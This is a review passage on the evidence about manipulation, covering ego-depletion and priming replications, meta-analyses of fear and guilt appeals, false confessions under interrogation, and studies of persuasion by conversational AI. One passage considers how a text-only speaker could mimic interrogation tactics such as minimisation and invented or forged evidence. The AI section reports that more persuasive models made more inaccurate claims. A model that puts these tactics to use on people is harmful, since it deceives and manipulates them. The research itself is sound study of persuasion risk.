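The large replications set fairly tight limits on how well these particular methods could work. Even at the top of the 2016 interval, a d of 0.15, the average person who had done the tiring task would perform worse than only about 56% of those who had not. For the primes that independent teams tested, the top of the interval is 0.03, and the corresponding figure is 51%. A persuader would hardly notice the benefit of either method. Extra intelligence would not help much with these methods as they stand, because choosing the right moment does not make an ineffective cue work.

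These limits apply to small doses, however. The tiring tasks lasted minutes, and the volunteers could go home afterwards. *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, which describes another failed replication, suggests that short, artificial tasks may miss what happens in daily life. Exploratory results from Vohs's project also suggest this, since the effect was larger among people who said they felt more tired. Losing a night's sleep is much more tiring than crossing out letters, and the evidence on police interrogation is a better guide to its effects.

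Priming researchers also tested only cues that psychologists thought of. A computer search might find stronger ones, as it did with altered photographs. But nobody has shown that a search over words could change a decision that matters to the person making it.

The failed replications are least informative about manipulation that people notice. A listener can think about and respond to a frightening story, a lie from a trusted friend or three weeks of nagging, and none of these depends on a cue that she doesn't notice.

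## Meta-analyses of fear, guilt and other emotional appeals

Health campaigns rely heavily on frightening messages, so meta-analyses can average hundreds of experiments. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes a typical fear appeal as telling people that something very bad will happen to them unless they do what the speaker recommends.

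In a fear appeal, the speaker describes a serious harm, makes listeners feel that it could happen to them and recommends a way to prevent it. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, quote a message that told women one in fourteen of them would develop breast cancer and added, "You also run that risk!" A milder version gave the same figure without the personal warning. Both versions could be accurate. Such a message, like the graphic pictures on cigarette packets, is not manipulation if the fear it causes is in proportion to the danger.

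The main theory of when fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* summarises its central idea, that a frightened person can try to control either the danger or the fear. If she believes that the recommended act would work and that she can manage it, she controls the danger by doing it. Otherwise she tries to control the fear. Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had already described such reactions in 1953, and *Appeal to fear in health care* lists them: people stop paying attention, turn on the speaker or play down the threat. The mother who is still driving may give up her car when her son warns that she might kill a child, provided a bus stops outside her door. If she lives five miles from the nearest shop, she may just tell him to stop being morbid.

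### How well fear works

Witte and Mike Allen tested these ideas in a meta-analysis in 2000. They concluded that stronger fear persuades better, but that fear appeals work only with an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended act works or that they can do it. Stressing that the act works had an average effect of d = 0.40 in 24 comparisons with 4,348 people, and stressing that people can do it had an average effect of d = 0.41 in 21 comparisons with 3,873 people.

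Tannenbaum and her colleagues later combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. The average effect across attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.35. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

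Threatening messages raised fear much more than they changed what people thought or did. In the 71 samples that measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation (d = 1.00). *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* points out that fear does not determine what a person will do about it. In 27 samples on driving safety, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.11, and the interval included zero.

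Efficacy statements roughly doubled the average effect of fear appeals, from 0.21 to 0.43. In Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's experiment on smokers, fear had no effect on intention to quit when the message gave smokers little assurance that they could (d = −0.01), but a large effect when it gave them more (d = 0.81). Fear also worked better for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, than for one that people must repeat, such as exercise (0.43 versus 0.21). Samples with more women showed slightly larger effects.

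Tannenbaum and colleagues also reported the three outcomes separately, according to what the message stressed. The table gives the 95% interval for each average effect.

| What the message stressed | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious the harm is | 0.06 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.42 |
| How likely the listener is to suffer it | −0.51 to 1.47 | 0.15 to 0.59 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
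| Both | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.63 |

Messages that stressed both seem to have changed behaviour at least as much as attitudes. This is surprising, since people often fail to act on their attitudes, but the figures for attitudes and behaviour come from different experiments, and behaviour was often self-reported.

Publication bias looks less serious here than in the research on priming. Small studies did not report systematically larger effects, and the 22 samples from theses and conference papers had an average effect size of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for samples from journals. However, the experiments ran from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), so nearly all predate the spread of preregistration.

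### The dispute over backfiring

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, act or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average, but 12 of the 248 samples showed a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction. That is about twice as many as chance would produce if no message had any effect. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a later case in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to promote vaccination, which strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

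Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok argued in 2013 that most of the evidence could not test the theory. They wanted experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour rather than intentions. Only six experiments qualified, and in those a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In 2018, Kok and colleagues concluded that fear appeals are effective only in very rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published responses.

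The main reply is that fear appeals without an efficacy statement still had a positive average effect (the 0.21 above). In one response to Kok, Benjamin White and Dolores Albarracín compared strong threats with weak ones and found an average d of 0.20 in favour of the stronger threat, across 48 comparisons with 6,432 people.

This does not fully answer the critics, who worry about people like the smoker who has failed to quit five times. A message without an efficacy statement still reaches many people who already know they can make an appointment. Good evidence on behaviour is also scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. On the present evidence, fear usually helps a little,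 and efficacy matters more than extra fear.

### Guilt and anger

A guilt appeal shows someone suffering, often suggests that the listener is partly responsible and usually offers a way to make amends, such as a donation. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies with 7,512 people and found an average effect of 0.19, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.28, measured in Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. This average includes the effect on guilt itself, which was 0.46. The effects on persuasion were smaller, at 0.14 for attitudes, 0.29 for intentions and 0.16 for behaviour.

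Blaming the listener seems to make a message less persuasive. Messages that held the listener responsible had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for those that only described the suffering. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may dispute the blame, or feel responsible for helping even when they did not cause the harm. Daniel O'Keefe had earlier compared blatant guilt appeals with subtler ones in five studies and found that the blatant ones persuaded less, so more emotional pressure does not reliably make a message more persuasive.

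Guilt appeals may have little effect partly because people resent them. In a meta-analysis by Monique Turner and Stephen Rains, guilt appeals made people feel moderately guilty and moderately angry, but had only a small effect on attitudes or intentions. Political attack advertisements, which often try to make voters angry or afraid, do no better on average than positive ones. The difference was about d = 0.02 in 27 comparisons with 29,035 people.

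Even the small average effect of guilt appeals may be too high. Peng and colleagues' statistical checks found no publication bias, but the average effect was 0.01 in the four unpublished studies and 0.22 in the 22 published ones. Four unpublished studies are too few to establish whether publication bias inflated the overall average.

Two older meta-analyses found that people who had actually done something wrong complied more readily with a later request, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 (a d of between 0.5 and 0.6). Peng and colleagues note that guilt may not be the whole explanation. Still, a manipulator might gain more by first leading someone to do something slightly wrong than by only sending a reproachful message.

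### Whether emotion beats argument

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model around 1980. Its main prediction is that how much an argument's quality matters depends on how carefully people are thinking. "Elaboration" means thinking through what a message says. People with the motive and ability to do so take the "central route", while others take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise.

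In a 1981 experiment, students heard a proposal that everyone at their university should pass a final examination to graduate. Some students thought it might start the next year, and others thought it would start in ten years, long after they had left. Strong arguments persuaded the first group much better than weak ones did. The second group responded more to whether the proposal came from an expert body or a school class.

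Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis examined how argument quality combines with these two ways of thinking. In thirteen comparisons from it, with 1,684 people, strong arguments had an overall advantage over weak ones of d = 0.39 (interval 0.22 to 0.56). The closest equivalent for emotion is White and Albarracín's comparison of strong threats with weak ones, where the effect was 0.20 (interval 0.04 to 0.36). On this evidence, emotion does not outperform argument, and argument may have the advantage, though the intervals overlap.

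However, "argument quality" is a misleading name for what these experiments varied. Researchers usually chose the strong and weak arguments by asking other people to react to them, so a strong argument was one that people found convincing, whether or not it was sound. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* adds that strong arguments tended to promise better consequences. For example, telling a student that an exam will raise her salary promises her more than telling her that it will let her compare marks with her friends, even if the evidence for both claims is equally good. The weak arguments were also weak on purpose, whereas a mild threat can be a good message.

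Comparisons between studies with different designs can mislead even more. Suppose people who see no message score 40 on average, those who see a calm message score 48 and those who see a frightening one score 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The effect of the frightening message is 0.5 compared with no message but 0.1 compared with the calm one. Tannenbaum and colleagues' average of 0.29 mixes both kinds of comparison, so the fact that it is lower than Carpenter's 0.39 doesn't show that arguments persuade more than fear does. A fear appeal also contains an argument, since a real danger is a reason to act.

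Across 30 other choices between two versions of a persuasive message, tested in 1,149 studies with 280,591 people, the typical difference between versions was only about d = 0.20. Results varied so much that, for 28 of the 30 choices, a new comparison could plausibly favour either version. Some of the d values in the table are converted from correlations.

| Versions compared | Average d | Range expected to cover 95% of new comparisons |
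|---|---|---|
| A confusing phrase before a sales pitch, or the pitch alone | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| More evidence or less | 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.86 |
| Strong or weak assurance that people can do what is recommended | 0.41 | −0.28 to 1.14 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 0.39 | −0.17 to 0.97 |
| Humorous or serious | 0.24 | −0.63 to 1.15 |
| Strong or weak threat | 0.20 | −0.86 to 1.32 |
| Identifiable victim or anonymous one | 0.10 | −0.35 to 0.57 |
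| Negative or positive political advertisement | 0.02 | −0.89 to 0.93 |

The two reliable choices are at the top. In the first, a seller might say that some cards cost 300 pennies, then add that this is three dollars and a bargain. The odd phrase apparently disrupts the listener's resistance just before the pitch. This is fairly pure manipulation, but the evidence comes from only 14 experiments with 1,106 people, and such requests are usually small. The second, giving more evidence, looks like rational persuasion, but some listeners may have been impressed only by the amount, like the mother faced with forty studies of older drivers.

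### What ordinary messages show about a ceiling

None of these averages is an upper limit on how much an emotional appeal can persuade. Two versions of a message may differ little in effect because both persuade well, and an average over many messages includes poor ones. In the research on fear, 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students, and most experiments measured the result on the same day. The messages generally recommended things that listeners had reason to want, such as avoiding cancer. We can therefore infer little from these results about whether fear could make someone act against her own interests.

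The best evidence of a limit concerns the amount of fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers compared high fear with moderate fear. On average the stronger message did no better (d = −0.05), which suggests that the benefit levels off. However, the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, and one sample of 59 people had an extreme result of −2.58. Without it, the simple average of the samples changes from −0.06 to 0.06, which still shows no clear gain from extra fear. A persuader may therefore gain little by making a moderately frightening message more frightening, but she could still choose a better message or a more vulnerable listener.

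Choosing the best of many ordinary messages may not help much either. *Short messages encouraging compliance with COVID-19 public health guidelines* describes a 2020 study in which Americans rated 56 messages for persuasiveness. The four top-rated messages then had minimal effects on people's intentions in three preregistered experiments. People may be poor judges of what will persuade them, or most of them may already have intended to comply.

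None of these messages was written for one particular person. A campaign sends the same leaflet to a smoker who fears cancer and a smoker who fears for her children, and it cannot answer their objections. Sorting audiences and messages into broad types raised the typical effect of the message choices by only about 0.12 in d, even for the most favourable type. Argyle et al. (2025) had language models customise political messages and found the messages about equally persuasive across conditions. Both results are evidence against large, easy gains from tailoring, but neither involved a persuader who knew a listener well and could keep trying for months.

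Some individual results are also far above the average. In 1974 Reginald Smart and Dianne Fejer reported that frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on people's intentions to use it, with d = −0.05 among 856 non-users and −0.17 among 249 users. When they tried the same approach with a fictional drug on 194 people, d was 1.66. The experimenters were the only source of information about the fictional drug, whereas people had already heard a lot about marijuana elsewhere.

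## False confessions as a record of manipulation under control

A police interrogator can come close to being a suspect's only source of information, much as Smart and Fejer were for people who had never heard of their fictional drug. He decides who enters the room, when the suspect sleeps and what she learns about the case. If she is innocent, getting her to confess is hard, because she normally knows first-hand that she didn't commit the crime, and a confession could send her to prison for decades. A proven false confession is evidence that influence can sometimes overcome both direct knowledge and strong self-interest. That influence is part manipulation and part coercion, since a suspect in custody can't leave.

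American police once beat suspects routinely. They turned mainly to psychological methods after 1936, when the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of three Black men who had been beaten into confessing. Since 1969 the Court has allowed police to lie to suspects about the evidence, which much of the world forbids. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews what psychologists have learned about these methods, updating the American Psychology-Law Society's 2010 review.

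### From the closed door to the confession

The most influential American interrogation method, the Reid technique, begins with an interview meant to reveal whether the suspect is lying. Investigators learn to look for signs such as slouching or avoiding eye contact. But even trained people are poor at detecting lies this way, and untrained people are right only about 54% of the time. An innocent person who seems nervous may therefore face an interrogator who is already sure she is guilty.

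An innocent suspect may well face her interrogator without a lawyer. In an experiment by Kassin and Norwick, 81% of innocent participants signed away their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants said they did so because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

The technique's manual recommends questioning the suspect in a small, bare, soundproofed room, away from family and friends. This removes anyone who might reassure her or contradict the interrogator, just when she most wants company. Most interrogations last between half an hour and two hours, but those that produce false confessions often go on far longer. With each hour, she wants more to get out. If the questioning runs through the night, she also becomes worse at concentrating, foreseeing consequences and resisting leading questions.

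The interrogator states the suspect's guilt as a fact, interrupts her denials and rejects her alibi. His certainty can also make her react in ways that look like evidence of guilt. When Kassin and colleagues led volunteer interrogators to presume guilt, the interrogators questioned suspects more aggressively. The suspects then sounded defensive, and people who listened to the tapes judged them guilty even when they were innocent.

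If accusing a suspect doesn't produce a confession, American police may invent evidence, such as a fingerprint or a failed lie-detector test. Marty Tankleff, aged 17, found his parents lying in pools of blood and spent several hours denying that he had attacked them. A detective then lied to him, saying that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. His father never regained consciousness. Tankleff broke down and confessed, and it took him 18 years to clear his name.

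The interrogator also tries to make the consequences of confessing seem milder, a tactic called minimisation. He offers sympathy and a moral excuse, then asks a question to which either answer is an admission, such as whether the killing was cold-blooded or an accident. American courts usually exclude a confession that police obtained with an explicit promise of leniency, but suggesting that the killing was an accident is not an explicit promise. Kassin and McNall had people read a murder interrogation in which the detective promised leniency, offered excuses, or did neither. Those who read the version with excuses expected a lighter sentence than those who read the version with neither, much as if the detective had promised one.

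By now confession can look like the way out because it may bring sleep, a phone call or a trip home within the hour, whereas prison is distant and, to someone who knows she is innocent, seems avoidable. Her innocence can even make confessing easier. In experiments by Perillo and Kassin, innocent people were more likely to confess to crashing a computer after hearing that it had recorded their keystrokes, presumably because they expected the recording to clear them. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he did not commit, said he had told the police what they wanted to hear because he thought it would be all right in the end.

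A bare admission is not enough for a trial, so the interrogator then works to turn it into a story with details.

### Giving in and coming to believe

Most of what the suspect has gone through so far could make him comply without changing his beliefs. Allen Chesnet, a sixteen-year-old in Maryland with a learning disability, had cut his hand while working in his basement. A television reporter covering the murder of Chesnet's neighbour noticed the bleeding and told the police. Drizin and Leo (2004) describe what followed in *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*. Officers showed Chesnet photographs of the murder scene, and the lead detective faked a call from the crime laboratory and told him that his DNA matched blood from the scene. Chesnet put his head down and cried, then began telling them what he thought they wanted to hear. He described a single stab wound, though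 the killer had stabbed the woman many times and strangled her. He later said he had expected to go home if he confessed and to jail if he did not. Another man eventually pleaded guilty to the murder.

Peter Reilly came to believe his own false confession. In 1973, when he was 18, he found his mother beaten to death. After hours of questioning, the police told him he had failed a lie-detector test, which they said was infallible. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said. Hours later he thought it "really looks like I did it", and after that he described a vivid memory of cutting her throat with a razor. A jury convicted him, but the authorities soon cleared him.

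Reilly's first step towards believing he was guilty was not obviously irrational. Suppose a suspect thinks there is one chance in a thousand that he committed a crime and has no memory of it. Police tell him that he was incriminated by a test that always detects guilt and incriminates only one innocent person in 10,000. If he trusts them completely, by Bayes' rule he should raise his probability of guilt from 0.1% to 91%. If he allows a 1% chance that they would invent the result for an innocent man, he should raise it only to about 9%. A small suspicion of the police would therefore protect him more than great confidence in his memory. Reilly's vivid memory of the razor is harder to explain this way, because nobody had shown him evidence of what the killing looked like to the killer.

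Such beliefs often fade once the questioning stops, which is why the researchers Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo prefer to call these confessions "persuaded" rather than internalised. But some have lasted. In Iceland in the 1970s, six suspects confessed to two supposed murders after long interrogations in solitary confinement. Five came to distrust their own memories, and their false beliefs lasted from a month to several years. In Nebraska, a police psychologist suggested to suspects in a murder case, later known as the Beatrice Six, that they had repressed their memories of it. DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, but two still had vivid "memories" of the killing.

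### The record of proven cases

Drizin and Leo collected 125 American cases in which the confession was certainly false. In some, no crime had happened, or the confessor could not have been present. One man, for example, was in jail at the time of the murder. In others, scientific evidence excluded the confessor or police identified the real culprit. Murder was the most serious charge in 81% of the cases.

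The length of the interrogation was available in only 44 cases. The average was 16.3 hours and the median 12. Only seven lasted less than six hours, while five lasted more than a day. By contrast, more than 90% of ordinary American interrogations last less than two hours. The times for the 44 cases are rough, because some came from newspapers, and because lawyers sometimes report time in custody as time under questioning. A total of 16 hours may include long periods when the suspect sat alone.

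Vulnerability plainly matters in false confessions. About a third of the confessors were under 18, and the youngest was seven. At least 28 had an intellectual disability and at least 12 had a mental illness. Counting each person once, Drizin and Leo's lists contain 65 people who were young, disabled or ill. The other 60, nearly half, were apparently adults without a recorded impairment, although records of age and health were incomplete.

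In a meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues summarise, suggestible people were much more likely to have made an apparently false confession in real cases (d = 1.09), but only somewhat more likely in experiments (d = 0.33). The difference may arise because real interrogations put more pressure on people's weaknesses, or because researchers cannot always confirm that a disputed confession was false.

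Sandra Hemme's case combines several of these conditions. She was heavily medicated and in severe pain in a psychiatric hospital when she confessed to a murder in Missouri. No witness or physical evidence connected her to it. According to the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025*, she served 43 years before she was cleared in December 2024.

The National Registry of Exonerations, which records wrongful convictions in the United States, had more than 3,600 cases when Kassin and colleagues wrote. The convicted person had confessed in 13% of all cases and 23% of homicide cases. According to MSUToday (2025), the Registry's *2024 Annual Report* lists 147 exonerations for that year, of which 15%, or about 22, involved a false confession. Levy's *April 14* (2026) quotes the next annual report, which had found 97 exonerations for 2025 by early April 2026. One of those exonerated was Patience Frazier,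 a Nevada woman who had pleaded guilty to manslaughter after a stillbirth and whose case involved a false confession.

None of these figures measures how often interrogation makes innocent people confess. The 13% is the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a confession. Calculating a base rate would require the number of innocent people whom police interrogated, including those they released. The registry also leaves out anyone who confessed but was never convicted, which was true of 81 of Drizin and Leo's 125. Other false confessors remain in prison or served their sentences without proving their innocence. Interrogators may therefore fail to get confessions from nearly all innocent suspects, or there may be many more false confessions than the known cases.

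The same uncertainty affects the long interrogations. Length probably wears people down, but police may also question someone for longer when the evidence against her is weak, which is more likely if she is innocent. An innocent person's resistance also makes an interrogation longer, whether or not the extra hours cause her to confess. People respond differently even in a single case. Five teenagers confessed to raping a jogger in New York's Central Park in 1989, but a sixth, Steve Lopez, refused, although all the others had named him as a ringleader.

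A false confession can look like good evidence. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University has recorded 455 American exonerations by DNA, more than 100 of which involved false confessions. Nearly all of those confessions contained details that prosecutors argued only the culprit could have known. An innocent person has to learn such details from somebody, and officers can reveal them through leading questions or, as with Chesnet, photographs. Jurors who do not know this will give the details far too high a likelihood ratio. Of the 37 people in Drizin and Leo's collection who went to trial, 30 were found guilty.

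### What experiments add

In experiments on false confessions, researchers know who is innocent and can change one tactic at a time. In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel warned students that touching a certain key would crash the computer, then had them type letters that another person read aloud. The computer crashed, though nobody had touched the key, and the experimenter accused the student and asked for a signed confession. In some sessions the person reading the letters, who worked for the experimenters, claimed to have seen the student press the key. This lie raised the share who signed from 48% to 94%.

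Overall, 69% signed, 28% privately told someone else that they had done it, and 9% invented details of how. Among students who typed fast and heard a false witness, everyone signed, 65% came to believe they had done it, and 35% invented details. None of the students who typed slowly and heard no false witness came to believe it. Fast typists had good reason to be unsure which keys they had pressed, so the experiment is better evidence about uncertain memories than about clear ones.

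Pressing a key by accident is also not a crime, so Melissa Russano and colleagues (2005) gave students a chance to cheat. Each student worked on problems with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters, and was told to solve some of them alone. In half of the sessions the partner asked for help on those problems, and most students who helped knew they were breaking the rule. The experimenter then accused both guilty and innocent students and asked them to sign a confession. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a confession, calculated from the other two columns.

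| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Explicit offer of leniency | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

Both tactics led more people to confess. But confessions rose proportionally more among innocent people than among guilty people, so each confession became weaker evidence of guilt. An interrogator who counted only confessions would wrongly conclude that his methods were improving.

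Steven Frenda and colleagues (2016) kept some of their 88 participants awake all night in the laboratory. In the morning they asked all the participants to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed a forbidden key during an earlier visit. Half of the sleepless participants signed at the first request, compared with 18% of those who had slept. The odds of signing were thus about 4.5 times as high, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.8, whereas the large replications of ego depletion found about 0.1 or less. A sleepless night therefore seems to make people far easier to influence than a few minutes of tiring work does, though this was one modest experiment in which signing had no serious consequences. Some participants may also have been too tired to read the statement carefully.

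In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that they had led students to remember crimes they never committed. They interviewed each student three times about a theft or an assault that had supposedly happened in early adolescence and involved the police. The interviewer said that the student's parents had described it, mixed in true details such as a friend's name, and asked the student to picture how it might have happened. By the third interview, Shaw and Porter classified 21 of the 30 students, or 70%, as having a false memory.

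The figure depends on what counts as a memory. In 2018, Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek reclassified the students' accounts, separating those who seemed to remember the crime from those who accepted that it had happened and speculated about it. They found that fewer than a third had a false memory. Many of the rest still falsely believed they had committed a crime, which is enough for an internalised confession. However, the students had no reason to fear punishment, and most adults would find it easier to doubt a memory from when they were twelve than a memory of a recent event.

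Catlin and colleagues combined experiments of this general kind in a 2023 meta-analysis. Compared with information-gathering interviews, in which the interviewer builds rapport and asks open questions, accusatory methods multiplied the odds of a false confession by 3.83 and the odds of a true one by 0.56. If 60% of guilty people and 10% of innocent people confessed in information-gathering interviews, these odds ratios would imply rates of about 46% and 30% under accusatory methods. A guilty person would then be about 1.5 times as likely to confess as an innocent one, down from 6 times.

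Compared with information gathering, false evidence alone multiplied the odds of a false confession by 4.34 and minimisation by 4.00. Compared with plain, direct questioning, the figures were 2.88 and 2.61. Minimisation was therefore about as dangerous as false evidence, although it requires only a sympathetic manner rather than an outright lie.

### Words without the room

These volunteers were free to leave, and many confessed within minutes, so custody is not necessary for a false confession to something minor and plausible. Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade got the same result with doctored video that seemed to show participants stealing money in a computer gambling game. Every participant confessed, and most came to believe they had stolen the money. In other experiments, false evidence still had an effect when confessing would cost participants money, though that penalty is far smaller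 than a prison sentence.

Almost all the evidence on confessions to murder comes from people whom the police controlled. No experimenter could ethically lie to a free person about a murder to see whether she confessed, so it is hard to separate the effects of what suspects are told from the effects of custody. Custody probably matters most for compliance, because a person who is free to leave does not need to confess to get out. The Central Park teenagers retracted their confessions immediately. Internalisation depends more on what the suspect hears, and Shaw and Porter's students came to believe they had committed serious acts after three conversations in an ordinary university setting. But the lasting false beliefs in Iceland followed solitary confinement, which may have kept people from recovering their confidence.

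Minimisation would be the easiest interrogation method to reproduce through text alone, since Kassin and McNall's participants inferred leniency from reading a transcript. A speaker limited to text could also invent evidence and, if the channel carried files, send forged documents or pictures to support it. The speaker could accuse, repeat the accusation and reject every denial for as long as the listener kept reading. These methods should work best on something the listener is already unsure about, such as what she said at a party three years ago.

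The rest of the mechanism would be much harder to reproduce. A speaker who has only text cannot keep a person awake against her will, or offer her an end to an ordeal that she can end herself by closing the chat. The speaker could create a different ordeal by threatening to publish her secrets, but that would be coercion. Some people talk to chatbots for hours, night after night, and these conversations could become as long and tiring as an interrogation without anyone being confined. It is unknown whether the effects would be similar, since these people, unlike suspects, want to be there.

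The greatest practical difference may be that a listener at home can check what he is told. Chesnet could not call the laboratory about his DNA, and Tankleff could not visit his father. Roman Zadorov, whom Israeli detectives questioned on and off for several days about a girl's murder, tried to check. Detectives had told him that her blood was on his tools and clothing, and that night he asked his cellmate whether police could make up evidence. The cellmate, an undercover detective, said they would not. Zadorov went on to confess, and a court later overturned his conviction.

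## Experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive

Volunteers who argue with a chatbot are far freer than a suspect in custody. Nobody punishes them for keeping their opinion, and they can usually leave within minutes, so the chatbot can only use words to change their minds.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model by text and then rated it again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Participants earned the same if they left after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 percentage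 points towards the model's position.

A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 3 percentage points more than a 200-word message from the same model, which moved readers 6.1 points.

### Testing a machine's supposed advantages

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several advantages that people expect a machine persuader to have. They compared models of different sizes and gave some of them information about the listener. They also varied the prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people).

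| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 pp |
| A newer GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 pp |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, in openly available models | 2.3 pp |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, in commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | 0.3 pp (not significant) |
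| A prompt to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 pp |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 pp |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a listener's belief. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Some arguments for superhuman persuasion rely on a simulated listener, and this simple version worked on real people. The study's preprint (2025) reports that the method raised one small model's effect from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching a far larger commercial model. Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice. A search over more varied drafts might do better, since all the drafts at a given turn followed the same prompt.

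The result for personal information is some evidence against another of those arguments, that a machine would win by finding the right approach for each person. Some models received the listener's initial rating and her written explanation of it, and others also received her age, gender, party and similar details. No method increased persuasion by more than 1 pp. People may differ less in what persuades them than the argument assumes, at least on questions of policy. But a model can also learn about its listener as they talk, so information given to it beforehand adds less.

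Hackenburg and colleagues also tried psychologically inspired prompts, telling some models to appeal to the listener's moral values and others to use deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks open questions and listens without judging. Both did worse than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which had an effect of 8.3 percentage points. The prompt to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points. These results don't show that moral appeals and deep canvassing are weak when people use them, since listeners may find a sympathetic machine less convincing than a sympathetic person.

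### Diminishing returns to size

Larger models are only slightly better at writing a single persuasive message. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages, written by 24 models on ten American political issues, in an experiment with 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the average effect was 5.77 percentage points, about the same as for a message written by a person, and a further tenfold increase in size might add less than 1 percentage point. Larger models seemed to owe their small lead to being coherent and staying on the subject. Once a model does both reliably, making it larger can do little to improve a 200-word message.

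Conversation leaves more room for improvement, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.6 pp, although this is still a diminishing return. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The newer GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 pp, compared with 10.5 pp for GPT-4.5 and about 9 pp for Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger.

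Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and post-training with personal information would have an effect of 15.9 percentage points on average, and 26.1 percentage points among people who had disagreed at the start.

### More claims, and more false ones

The more persuasive versions also tended to make more checkable claims, such as the year a law took effect. The number of these claims in a conversation, its claim density, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions in the 2025 study, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

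An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the prompt to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o's claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

In the most persuasive combinations, the average conversation contained 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across the whole study, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced about three times as many accurate claims per conversation as the study average (16 rather than 5) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (7 rather than 1).

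The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the study, suggests that a model doing this eventually runs out of reliable facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The models trained on earlier persuasive conversations provide better evidence. Their claims became almost 5 percentage points more accurate and they lost no persuasive power, so accuracy and persuasiveness do not always conflict.

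The link between facts and persuasion may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven mostly newer models, in which half of the models got the same prompt to use facts and evidence. The prompt did not increase persuasion overall. In the second experiment, it seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but it cut the share of people GPT-5 persuaded from 20% to 11%. When another model rated the conversations, those with more named sources and numbers had not changed opinions more. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call their representative, though a chatbot may do this mainly when the listener is already being persuaded.

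These ratings do not directly contradict the findings on claim density, because a conversation can contain many claims without citing any sources. They do show that telling a model to argue from evidence does not reliably make it persuasive.

### Against the best human persuaders

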